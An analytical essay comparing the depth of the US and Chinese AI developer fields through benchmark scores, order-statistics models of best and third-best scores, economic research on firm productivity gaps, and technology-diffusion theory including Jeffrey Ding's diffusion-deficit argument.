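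The count also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that six companies had a model above 50 on the firm's Intelligence Index in mid-July, up from two in early June. xAI (which the firm lists as SpaceXAI), Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai had joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

The leading developer within each country also changes. In Epoch AI's September data, the developer of the best Chinese model changed ten times between January 2025 and August 2026, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each leading at some point. Three of those changes involved margins below half a point and may be measurement error. The American lead changed five times among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the US government's testing centre used in May to estimate China's lag, ranked fourth among Chinese developers' best models on the ECI when it came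 out, 1.8 points behind Kimi K2.6. In its own paper, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. An updated V4 Pro gained about six points by mid-August.

### Harder tests give a different picture

In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index, giving 60 per cent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers and adding harder tasks in coding and scientific research (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With the new tests, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12.

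The best American developers scored 58 (Anthropic), 57 (OpenAI) and 50 (Google) on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Yang Liang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives 32 for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, below the 36 of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. The gap between the two countries' third-place developers was therefore as much as 18 points, compared with 12 points between their first-place developers. Closed Chinese models, perhaps from Alibaba or ByteDance, could make the third-place gap smaller. Comparing third places makes China look further behind on this index, where it has one developer well ahead of its others, although the same comparison made China look closer on the ECI.

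By 6 December the American leaders had advanced again. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. No Chinese model was in the top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro came twelfth with 47, though it had ranked fourth on the old version of the index. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they give more weight to long, difficult work than to knowledge questions, and that they may have exposed a gap that older benchmarks did not show.

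Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would inflate most Chinese developers' scores on public tests. But private tests do not all favour American developers. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7. Chinese developers' scores seem close together on some skills and far apart on others, so a depth figure should be reported with the name of its index.

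Google's rise also shows that trend lines for single companies can be unreliable. In July, scaling01 judged from the old Artificial Analysis index that Google was already behind Chinese models and its trend looked poor. By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new index.

### Why the best score rises with the number of developers

A country's best score tends to rise with its number of developers, even when the typical developer is no better. To see by how much, suppose each developer's best score is a random draw from a bell curve. The highest of n draws is below x only if all n are, which has probability Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw is below x. The mean of that distribution is the expected best score, in standard deviations above the average developer.

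| Developers | Expected best | Expected third best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.13 |

In September, the ECI scores of each country's top five developers had a standard deviation of roughly 3.5 points. With that spread, a country with ten developers instead of three would be expected to have a best score about 2.4 points higher, equivalent to about two months of progress.

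If the best American model instead came from a field of three developers and the best Chinese model from a field of ten, the 5.2-point gap between them would imply a gap of about 7.6 points between typical models. Comparing only the best labs would then understate the American lead, because the best of ten developers tends to be further above the typical one than the best of three. The developers in the table above aren't random draws, and the United States has more than three, so the 7.6-point figure is only an illustration.

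The third-best score depends even more on the number of developers than the best score does, rising by 1.5 standard deviations as that number goes from three to ten. Neither score is a good measure of a country's typical developer, but this sensitivity makes the third-best score useful for measuring how many strong developers the country has.

A maximum is also noisier than scores further down the list. Over many repeated draws of ten developers, the best score would have a standard deviation of 0.59 and the third-best 0.42. One lucky training run can raise the best score by any amount, but it can raise the third-best only as far as the previous second-best.

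Measurement error adds to the problem because the top-ranked model tends to be one whose error raised its score. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K3 implies a standard error of about 1.5 points. If three developers were equally capable and each score had an independent error of that size, the highest score would overstate their true level by about 1.3 points on average, or roughly a month of progress.

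### Developers that learn from one another

The table of expected scores assumes independent draws, but Chinese developers are far from independent. *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains that Z.ai's GLM-5 uses sparse attention, a DeepSeek technique that cuts the computing needed for long inputs by having the model process only their most relevant parts. Any rival can study and reuse the weights and methods that a developer publishes. Several Chinese developers may also have trained on outputs from the same American models, a practice called distillation.

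A simple way to model correlation between developers is to split each one's score into a part they all share and a part specific to that developer. If the shared part accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, the expected advantage of the best of n developers is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For ten developers, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the advantage from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations, about what four or five independent developers would give. A ρ of 0.8 reduces it to 0.69, less than three independent developers would give. Nobody has measured ρ for Chinese developers.

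Sharing methods can also narrow the gap between a country's first and third developers. If every developer adopts the best published method within months, their scores will cluster even if only one or two of them could have invented it. The followers' models are just as capable for users, but the country is making fewer independent attempts at the next advance than its number of developers suggests.

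### Insurance and divided resources

ECI scores support Gul's point about failure. If Moonshot and Alibaba had both dropped out in September, China's best score would have fallen by 2.2 points, or less than two months of progress. If Anthropic and OpenAI had dropped out, the United States' best score would have fallen by 5.4 points. Losing one company would have lowered either country's best score by less than one point, so China's extra protection mattered only if two leaders failed together. By December, Google's recovery had also given the United States a third company at the top.

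Having many developers protects a country against one company's bad decisions, but less against a problem that affects them all. A shortage of advanced chips would slow every Chinese developer at once, and so would losing access to American models, if they rely much on distilling those models.

A country with more strong developers is more likely to produce a surprise. If each developer had an independent 5 per cent chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. The true increase is smaller because developers share methods. Outside analysts can also be surprised by developers they don't follow. Someone who follows only the three best-known Chinese companies, for example, won't be watching when a food-delivery firm releases a model.

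The drawback is that scarce chips are divided among many companies. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models each took between 4.0 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train in 2025. The four Chinese companies did similar work in parallel, and their combined total is about a quarter of the estimate for the American model GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

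Whether China would have done better with one large run depends on how much extra computing raises a model's score and how much scores vary between companies. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing adds b points, and luck and ideas make companies' scores vary with a standard deviation of s points. Pooling four equal budgets adds 0.60b points, since the base-10 logarithm of four is 0.60. Keeping four independent companies adds 1.03s points to the expected best score, so separate companies do better if s is more than about 0.58b.

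The evidence on b is poor. GPT-5 used about 16 times as much computing as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 5 points higher in December 2025, which would put b near 4 if computing explained the whole difference. Separate companies would then do better than a pooled effort if s were above 2.3 points. Other pairs suggest that b is smaller. Qwen3-Max used an estimated three times as much computing as the smaller Qwen3 model and scored the same, though only the smaller one was a version built to reason at length. Grok 4 used more than seven times GPT-5's estimated computing and scored 2.6 points lower. These figures weaken the case for pooling, but the formula leaves out the computing that companies use for experiments before the final run.

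Concentrating resources in a few companies helps most with experiments. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* describes an industry panel where speakers argued that American firms have enough chips and money to run parallel lines of research that they may never disclose. A company that can try ten ideas at once gets many of the benefits of ten companies, and it can move its chips to whichever idea works. The number of companies therefore understates how many attempts the United States is making.

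Small developers also each have to do work that a large developer does once. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each. Open publication reduces some of this duplication. Z.ai, for example, did not have to invent sparse attention. A country whose companies share methods can divide its chips among more companies without repeating every discovery, but sharing also makes the companies' attempts more alike.

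## What has research on firms found about the best and the rest?

Economists have compared strong and weak firms for decades, and they often have records of thousands of firms in one industry, where an analyst of AI developers has about a dozen. They usually compare productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of input. Labour productivity counts only workers as the input. Total factor productivity (TFP) also counts capital, such as machines and buildings, and sometimes materials:

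A = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Here A is TFP, Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and M is materials. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If two factories have the same staff, machines and materials but one makes twice as much, its A is twice as high. A includes everything that affects output but is missing from the records, such as good management and errors in the data. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, calls it "a measure of our ignorance".

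### How far apart firms in one industry are

Syverson ranked the factories in each narrowly defined American manufacturing industry by total factor productivity. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same inputs. In an industry where the gap was one standard deviation wider than average, the ratio was about 2.3. A factory that is 10 per cent more productive than its rivals this year will typically still be 6 to 8 per cent more productive next year. More productive factories are also more likely to survive.

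Other countries often have wider gaps. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish manufacturing and service industries. Hsieh and Klenow found ratios of about 5 in China and India (*Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, 2008).

Hsieh and Klenow measured revenue productivity, which is a factory's physical productivity multiplied by the price of its product. In their model, a more efficient factory attracts more workers and machines, makes more, and has to lower its price to sell the extra output. Without distortions, this continues until revenue productivity is equal across the industry, so any remaining differences mean that workers and machines are in the wrong places. For example, a firm with political connections may borrow cheaply from a state bank and buy machines that an equally good rival would have put to better use.

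| | US, 1997 | China, 2005 | India, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity, 90th-to-10th percentile ratio | 3.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| TFP gain from removing all differences (%) | 43 | 87 | 128 |
| TFP gain from matching US efficiency (%) | – | 30 | 59 |

China's 4.9 is best compared with the American figure of 3.3, since Syverson's 1.92 comes from a different method. Even so, Hsieh and Klenow estimated that China could have raised its manufacturing productivity by 30 per cent in 2005, without improving any factory, by allocating workers and machines as well as the United States did.

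In 1998 China's possible gain from better allocation was 50 per cent, so the improvement since then had added about 2 per cent a year to productivity, perhaps a third of the growth in Chinese industry. State-owned firms had 41 per cent lower revenue productivity than private Chinese ones, perhaps because subsidies kept them in business. These figures describe factories two decades ago, so they don't show how well China now allocates chips among its AI developers.

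The size of the gains is uncertain. Hsieh and Klenow cautiously assumed that buyers switch between rival products only moderately easily. Assuming that they switch more easily raises China's total gain in 2005 from 87 to 184 per cent. Errors in the data inflate the estimates, because a factory that misreports its machinery looks unusually productive or unproductive. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2021), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, developed a correction that reduced the possible gains by 20 per cent in India and 60 per cent in the United States.

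Applying those corrections to the table would lower India's gain from 128 to about 102 per cent and the American gain from 43 to about 17 per cent. India's gain from matching American efficiency would then rise from 59 to about 73 per cent. This calculation is rough because the two studies cover different years, but it suggests that measurement error can exaggerate waste within each country without explaining the gap between them.

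### Is the gap growing?

In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) studied whether leading firms were pulling away from other firms. They did the work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Their 2019 revision used company accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014, covering only firms outside farming and finance that averaged more than 20 employees.

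"The Best versus the Rest", a 2016 OECD paper, defined the frontier as the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry across all the countries studied. That gave about 80 frontier firms in a typical industry and 400 to 500 in large ones such as retail. The group was chosen again each year, so firms could join or drop out. In 2013 frontier firms were three to four times as productive as the others.

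The table shows growth in labour productivity. A log point is roughly 1 per cent.

| 2001 to 2013 | Frontier, log points a year | Others, log points a year | Frontier, total growth (%) | Others, total growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 40 | 7 |
| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 54 | 5 |

Productivity at the leading firms kept growing during this period, which suggests that the slowdown in rich countries' productivity growth came from the other 95 per cent of firms. This weakens the common explanation that the world was running out of big innovations.

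Andrews and colleagues found a similar gap between frontier firms and the rest when they measured TFP, which allows for capital, so buying more machines alone does not seem to explain it. The gap also remained when they corrected for markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs, since firms that can charge higher prices look more productive. Markups explained at most about a third of the widening in services before the 2008 financial crisis, and most of that effect disappeared afterwards.

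### Weaker catch-up

Weak firms should find it easier to grow, because they can copy methods that others have already worked out. Andrews and colleagues measured this effect with an equation that, leaving out the control variables, is

growth of firm = δ × (frontier − firm) + γ × growth of frontier

The term in brackets is the log gap between the frontier's TFP and the firm's in the previous year. The coefficient δ measures how much faster a firm grows for each unit of that gap. It fell by almost 30 per cent between the late 1990s and 2010–2014, and most of the fall came before the financial crisis.

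If δ, the share of its gap to the frontier that a firm closes each year, fell from 0.10 to 0.07, the time a firm needed to close half the gap would rise from about 6.6 years to about 9.6, assuming the frontier stood still. Entry to the frontier also became harder. In services, 55 per cent of frontier firms in 2011–2013 had been there a year earlier, up from 48 per cent in 2001–2003.

Andrews and colleagues offer several explanations for the widening gap but could not separate their effects. One is that digital markets favour a few winners, because a company can copy software at almost no cost and a large network attracts more users. The gap widened most in data services, the category that includes Google. In information technology services, the top 2 per cent of firms also pulled away from the rest of the top 5 per cent, by 3.4 per cent a year in labour productivity.

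Another explanation is that new technology has become harder to adopt. A firm that buys software may need to retrain its staff and reorganise its work, and much of the knowledge this takes isn't written down. Competition may also have weakened. The share of young firms fell, while firms that repeatedly lost money became more likely to survive.

Regulation may have contributed to weaker competition. In ten service industries, the gap grew more where governments did less to open markets. Andrews and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of the widening might not have happened if governments had opened all these industries as quickly as telecommunications. The 2016 estimate was up to 50 per cent, as given in the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a reprint of the original paper.

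Overall productivity grew more slowly in industries where the gap between the best firms and the rest widened faster. The average rate of widening was associated with productivity growth about 0.6 percentage points a year lower. This is a correlation, and a slump that hurt weak firms most could produce the same pattern. A widening gap also need not harm a country if the leaders grow fast enough.

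### Disputes over the measurements

Because the top 5 per cent of firms are chosen again each year, some will be there after a lucky year, and the top-ranked AI model presents a similar problem. If luck became more important, the measured gap between the frontier and other firms would widen even if no firm had become lastingly better. Andrews and colleagues checked this by averaging each firm's productivity over three years, and the gap still widened. Frontier firms have also become more likely to stay at the frontier, which counts against luck as the explanation.

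A more serious weakness is that the database covers mainly larger firms, and its American firms are mostly publicly listed. The missing small firms may be even further behind, or may have followed a different trend. Studies with fuller data still support the general finding. The OECD reprint cites official records from 15 countries, most of which had growing productivity differences between firms, and a study of nearly all American businesses that found the same for labour productivity.

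Like Hsieh and Klenow's data, the accounts record revenue instead of physical output, and correcting for markups requires further assumptions. The capital figures also leave out most spending on training, brands and organisation. If leading firms spend more on these, part of their apparent productivity advantage comes from investment that the accounts don't record.

The OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* updates the main comparison with data for 2003 to 2020, and the gap in labour productivity still widens. It also describes a puzzle in the original research, which is that many technologies don't reach every firm even though they are non-rival, meaning that one firm can use them without leaving less for others.

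### How the best firm's size changes the national figure

A country's productivity depends on how many people work at its best firms as well as how good those firms are. Pakes and Olley (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, found that the industry's productivity rose after deregulation mainly because capital moved to more productive factories. Economists now use their method, the Olley-Pakes decomposition, to separate this effect from improvements within firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, write it as

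Φ = φ̄ + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(φᵢ − φ̄)

Φ is the industry's productivity, φᵢ is the productivity of firm i, and sᵢ is that firm's share of the industry, for example of its workers. The bars mark simple averages, which count every firm equally. The sum measures whether the more productive firms are also the larger ones, and economists call it the covariance of size and productivity. A covariance in statistics would also be divided by the number of firms, but that isn't needed here because the shares add up to one.

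Suppose an industry has three firms with productivities of 10, 4 and 4. The simple average is 6 and the average share is one third.

| | Best firm is large | Best firm is small |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of workers | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Highest productivity | 10 | 10 |
| Simple average | 6 | 6 |
| Covariance term | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Industry productivity | 7.6 | 5.2 |

In the first industry, the best firm adds (0.6 − 0.33) × (10 − 6), or about 1.07, to the covariance term. Each of the other firms adds (0.2 − 0.33) × (4 − 6), or about 0.27, because both its productivity and its share are below average. The total is 1.6. The first industry produces 46 per cent more per worker than the second, although the two contain identical firms and would look equal if compared by their best firms or their simple averages.

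Firms that close also affect the figure. If one of the weak firms in the first industry shut and its workers joined the other two in proportion to their size, productivity would rise from 7.6 to 8.5. Melitz and Polanec extended the decomposition to count such changes and applied it to Slovenia, where manufacturing productivity rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 1995 and 2000. They found that shifts in market share among surviving firms contributed two to three times as much to that growth as estimated with older methods.

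### What carries over to AI users

Most AI users that matter for the economy are firms, so this research applies to them directly. It gives no reason to expect two firms with the same model to benefit equally. Factories with the same measured inputs already differ in output by a factor of almost two, and an AI subscription is one more input that anyone can buy.

According to the OECD's review, adjusting the workforce, including managers' skills and the mix of staff, could close about a third of the productivity gap between typical and leading firms, and adjusting physical capital could close about a fifth. Earlier OECD research also suggested that technologies from the global frontier reach a country's weaker firms only after its own best firms have adapted them to local conditions. A country may therefore need some strong AI users at home even if its firms can rent the best models from abroad.

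The decomposition implies that if only a country's small firms use AI well, its national productivity will barely change, so the relevant figure is the share of workers or output in firms that use AI well. That figure can still be misleading in the short run, because the OECD warns that measured productivity may stagnate or even fall while firms adjust to AI.

### What carries over to AI developers

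The decomposition also works for developers if each developer's share is its share of users. In the invented example of countries A and B, A's five developers have an average score of 54, or 81 when weighted by users, so the covariance term is +27. B's developers average 75, or 67.5 when weighted by users, so its covariance term is −7.5.

The comparison between AI developers and ordinary firms is weaker when it comes to copying rivals. A struggling developer can download a rival's open-weight model and have all its capability at once, or train its own model on a stronger one's outputs, while a struggling factory has no such quick way to copy a rival's management and working habits. This may be why the best Chinese models trail by months, while the lagging firms that Andrews and colleagues studied fell further behind over more than a decade. But copying a model doesn't teach a developer how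 to build the next one, and that knowledge may spread as slowly as good management does.

Benchmark scores also don't measure productivity, because they ignore the chips, staff and money that went into a model. GPT-5 scored 5 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on the ECI but took an estimated 16 times as much computing to train. Which developer was more productive depends on how many points that extra computing should have added. If a tenfold increase in computing adds 2 points, GPT-5's expected lead was 2.4 points, and OpenAI was more productive. If a tenfold increase adds 6 points, the expected lead was 7.2, and Moonshot was more productive.

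A capability index also has an arbitrary zero, unlike a productivity scale. Analysts can still apply the decomposition to its scores, since it relies on differences, but they can't turn the result into a percentage gain the way Hsieh and Klenow did for factories.

Winner-takes-all effects are also hard to apply to AI capability. Productivity in data services partly reflects revenue, so a company with more customers can look more productive without having better technology. Gaining customers doesn't itself raise an AI developer's benchmark score, though the score might rise later if the developer spends the extra revenue on chips.

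The small number of developers is the hardest problem to fix. Andrews and colleagues had about 2,000 firms in a typical industry, so one lucky firm had little effect on the average of its frontier group. The table in the previous section has only 13 developers, and the top 5 per cent of 13 is less than one developer. With so few, one good release could change an estimate of catch-up.

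## How long do technologies take to spread, and does it decide which countries lead?

Andrews and colleagues found that weaker firms had become slower at catching up with the leaders in their industry. Countries also differ in how fast they take up new technology. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone who will eventually use it.

### The adoption curve

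The standard description of diffusion comes from American corn fields. Hybrid corn grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing genetically different plants, and it yields more than ordinary corn. Seed companies began selling it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to records from each state and farming district. Almost everywhere, the share of corn land planted with hybrids rose slowly at first, fastest around the middle and slowly again towards the end. The result is an S-shape, the logistic curve:

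share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b is the speed and a sets the starting date. If K is 100 per cent, this is the formula that CAISI uses for a model's chance of solving a task, with time in place of ability. The odds of adoption (the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not) then multiply by e^b each year. If b is 0.5, the odds grow by about 65 per cent a year, and the share takes eight years to climb from 12 to 88 per cent.

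Griliches explained the differences between areas mainly by profit. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, gives the details:

- **Starting date.** Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but farmers in parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate varieties for each area, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most.
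- **Speed.** Hybrids yielded 15 to 20 per cent more almost everywhere. Farmers with good land therefore gained more bushels per acre, and they switched faster.
- **Ceiling.** By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Midwest. They levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent in western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where harvests were so poor and unreliable that hybrid seed paid only on the better land.

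Almost no farmer planted hybrids on all his corn land in the first year he tried them. A survey that counted farmers would therefore have found higher adoption than one that counted acres.

### A head start against a faster spread

The curve shows how a country can get a technology later and still be ahead in using it. Suppose every firm in Countries A and B could eventually adopt a new technology. In A, 1 per cent of firms adopt it as soon as it appears, and the odds of adoption then grow at a rate of 0.5 a year. B gets the technology seven months (0.58 years) later, the average lag that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. B also starts at 1 per cent, but its odds grow at a rate of 0.7 a year.

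Taking logarithms turns each curve into a straight line:

A: ln(odds) = −4.6 + 0.5t
B: ln(odds) = −4.6 + 0.7(t − 0.58)

The lines cross when 0.5t = 0.7(t − 0.58), so B overtakes A after 2.04 years.

| Years since A started | Firms using it in A (%) | Firms using it in B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 18 |
| 9 | 48 | 79 |
| 15 | 95 | 99.6 |

When B overtakes the other country, fewer than 3 per cent of firms in either country use the technology, so an analyst would struggle to notice. B's lead peaks at about 31 percentage points in the ninth year, then shrinks as adoption in both countries approaches 100 per cent. The faster spread gives B several years of extra output, and whether that becomes a permanent advantage depends on how B uses it.

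In general, the time to overtake is the head start multiplied by B's rate and divided by the difference between the two rates. With these rates, each extra month of head start delays B by three and a half months. If B's rate were 0.55, overtaking would take more than six years, and at 0.5 it would never happen. B's lead also depends on how many of its firms could ever use the technology profitably. If only half could, A would regain the lead after about eight and a half years.

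### Two centuries of adoption lags

The seven-month head start in the example is very short by historical standards. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country or firm. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated the lags for 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity and the internet, in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years.

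Historical records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn worked backwards from how much of it the country used later. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country whose use is still rising steeply must have started recently. The 2008 version of their paper applies this method to the tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships, and dates the ships' adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

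In the 2008 version, the method put adoption more than ten years before invention for nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. Comin and Hobijn dropped these and the imprecise estimates, which left 836 pairs. Some of the impossible estimates came from African countries whose records reflect decolonisation or civil war, so the remaining sample may overrepresent countries with calmer histories.

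The average lag in that version was 47 years and the median was 35. Lags have shortened steadily for two centuries, and are about 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Some countries adopt most technologies sooner than others, but differences between countries accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in lags, compared with 54 per cent for differences between technologies.

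Japan is the clearest case of a country that moved from slow to fast adoption. Its lag in adopting steamships was about as long as Latin America's, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as fast as the United States did. Over the same period, its income per person rose from 42 per cent of the average for today's rich countries in 1870 to 126 per cent in 1980. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore also cut their lags as they grew rich. The timing doesn't prove that faster adoption caused the growth, because richer countries can also afford new technology sooner. Comin and Hobijn estimated that adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

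### Arriving sooner, used less

A country can get a technology early and still use it little. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures both the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to arrive, and the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses it after that, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The intensity measure adjusts for richer countries buying more of everything. On a chart of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down.

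They then compared older inventions with newer ones. The table gives typical values calculated from their fitted trends. "Western" covers 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag, Western countries (years) | Lag, other countries (years) | Intensity of use in other countries (% of Western) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 | 79 | 55 |
| 1900 | 20 | 34 | 37 |
| 1970 | 12 | 16 | 26 |

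Adoption lags converged, but the intensity of use diverged. The divergence is less certain, because the year of invention explains only 11 per cent of the variation in intensity outside the West. The same data could also fit a single drop around 1860, although the long trend fits slightly better.

According to Comin and Mestieri, these two trends explain much of the modern gap between rich and poor countries. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using the estimated lags and intensities reproduced three-quarters of that increase. Slow arrival accounted for most of the widening in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use accounted for most of it in the twentieth. The study doesn't explain why some countries use technology less.

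Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the logistic S-curve once analysts count how much each adopter uses them. The share of firms with a telephone can't exceed 100 per cent, but the number of calls can keep growing. In the worked example, A's firms could therefore be using the technology more heavily even though a larger share of B's firms use it.

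*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a recent World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, suggests that the divergence may be ending. It extends the data to 31 technologies and finds an average lag of only two years for 4G mobile networks. Developing countries' intensity of use was 135 per cent of the rich countries' level for 4G, against 44 per cent for the internet. But the 4G intensity figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The claim that intensity has converged for inventions since 1990 is based on only three technologies, all mobile networks, so it is weak evidence about how deeply people use digital technology.

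AI models reach a country even faster than mobile networks did, because a firm can download an open-weight model on the day its developer publishes it. If that takes only days, differences between countries must come mostly from how many firms use AI and how much they use it.

### Ding's argument about national power

The main breakthrough in hybrid corn happened in Connecticut, but farmers in the Midwest were the first to use it widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise in a similar way. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and combine with other inventions.

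Ding thinks a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses a general-purpose technology than on whether it dominates the most important new industries. The usual view, which Ding calls the leading-sector approach, is that dominating those industries matters most. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), written testimony for the US Senate's intelligence committee, distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce new breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread and adopt them across the economy.

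A country with strong innovation capacity but weak diffusion capacity has a "diffusion deficit", and Ding expects its rise to be harder to sustain than its inventions suggest. A country with the opposite profile has a "diffusion surplus", a term ChinaTalk quotes from his research, and should do better than its inventions suggest.

Ding's explanation for why some countries spread technology better is what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the education and training that give many ordinary engineers the ability to apply a new technology. He supports the theory with four main historical cases:

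- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** Ding told The Wire China that the key technology was cheap iron, which made early mechanisation possible. Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings, so machines spread through many industries.
- **The United States and Germany in the Second Industrial Revolution.** Germany had the most celebrated chemists and led the chemical industry. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and overtook Britain in productivity. Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, uses the American rise as a case that measures of innovation would have underestimated.
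- **Japan and the United States in the late twentieth century.** Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, which should have put Japan on course to overtake. Computers spread more widely in the American economy, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.
- **The Soviet Union from 1950 to 1970.** According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit*, an essay by Ding, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States and by 1970 spent the largest share of its output on research. In a comparison of countries across nine technologies, it ranked best at pioneering them and worst at adopting them throughout its economy. By the 1970s its productivity growth was slowing.

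The Japanese case is the most useful test because the two theories predicted different results. The Soviet case is harder to interpret, since central planning could have slowed both the spread of technology and growth in general.

### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

Ding told the Senate that China's position resembled the Soviet one. His evidence compared China with the United States on several measures.

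| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% |
| Universities with at least one author of a paper at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |

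The last two rows come from the Global Innovation Index, which combines dozens of indicators. Ding sorted a selection of them into two groups and averaged China's ranks in each. China was close to the United States on innovation and about 20 places behind on diffusion. Ding acknowledged that mobile payments and high-speed rail had spread very widely in China, but he considered these exceptions. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and factory software.

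Several of these indicators are doubtful. The university count uses research papers to represent the training of ordinary engineers, so it partly measures innovation, which Ding wants to separate from diffusion. Some of the innovation indicators are best-lab measures, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. A very large country is likely to score well on these for the same reason that a country's best AI model tends to improve with its number of developers. National averages have the opposite problem. They hide the gap between China's richest cities and its poorest provinces, much as an American average in 1940 would have hidden the difference between Iowa and Alabama.

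The data are also old. None is later than 2021, and Ding still used the 2017 ranking in his 2024 essay. In the testimony he repeated a judgement, made with two co-authors, that Chinese language models trailed by years rather than months, but by 2026 the best Chinese model was one to eight months behind. The misjudgement was about developers, so it doesn't refute his theory about users, but it shows how quickly evidence on China can go out of date. Surveys of firms' AI use test the deficit more directly than any of these measures.

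### Objections to the theory

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, found the book's historical argument persuasive but thought it worked mainly in hindsight (*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a 2025 journal roundtable by Drezner, Wei and colleagues). Analysts can't be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. If the benefits take decades to appear, one country may begin to overtake another long before any government would act on it.

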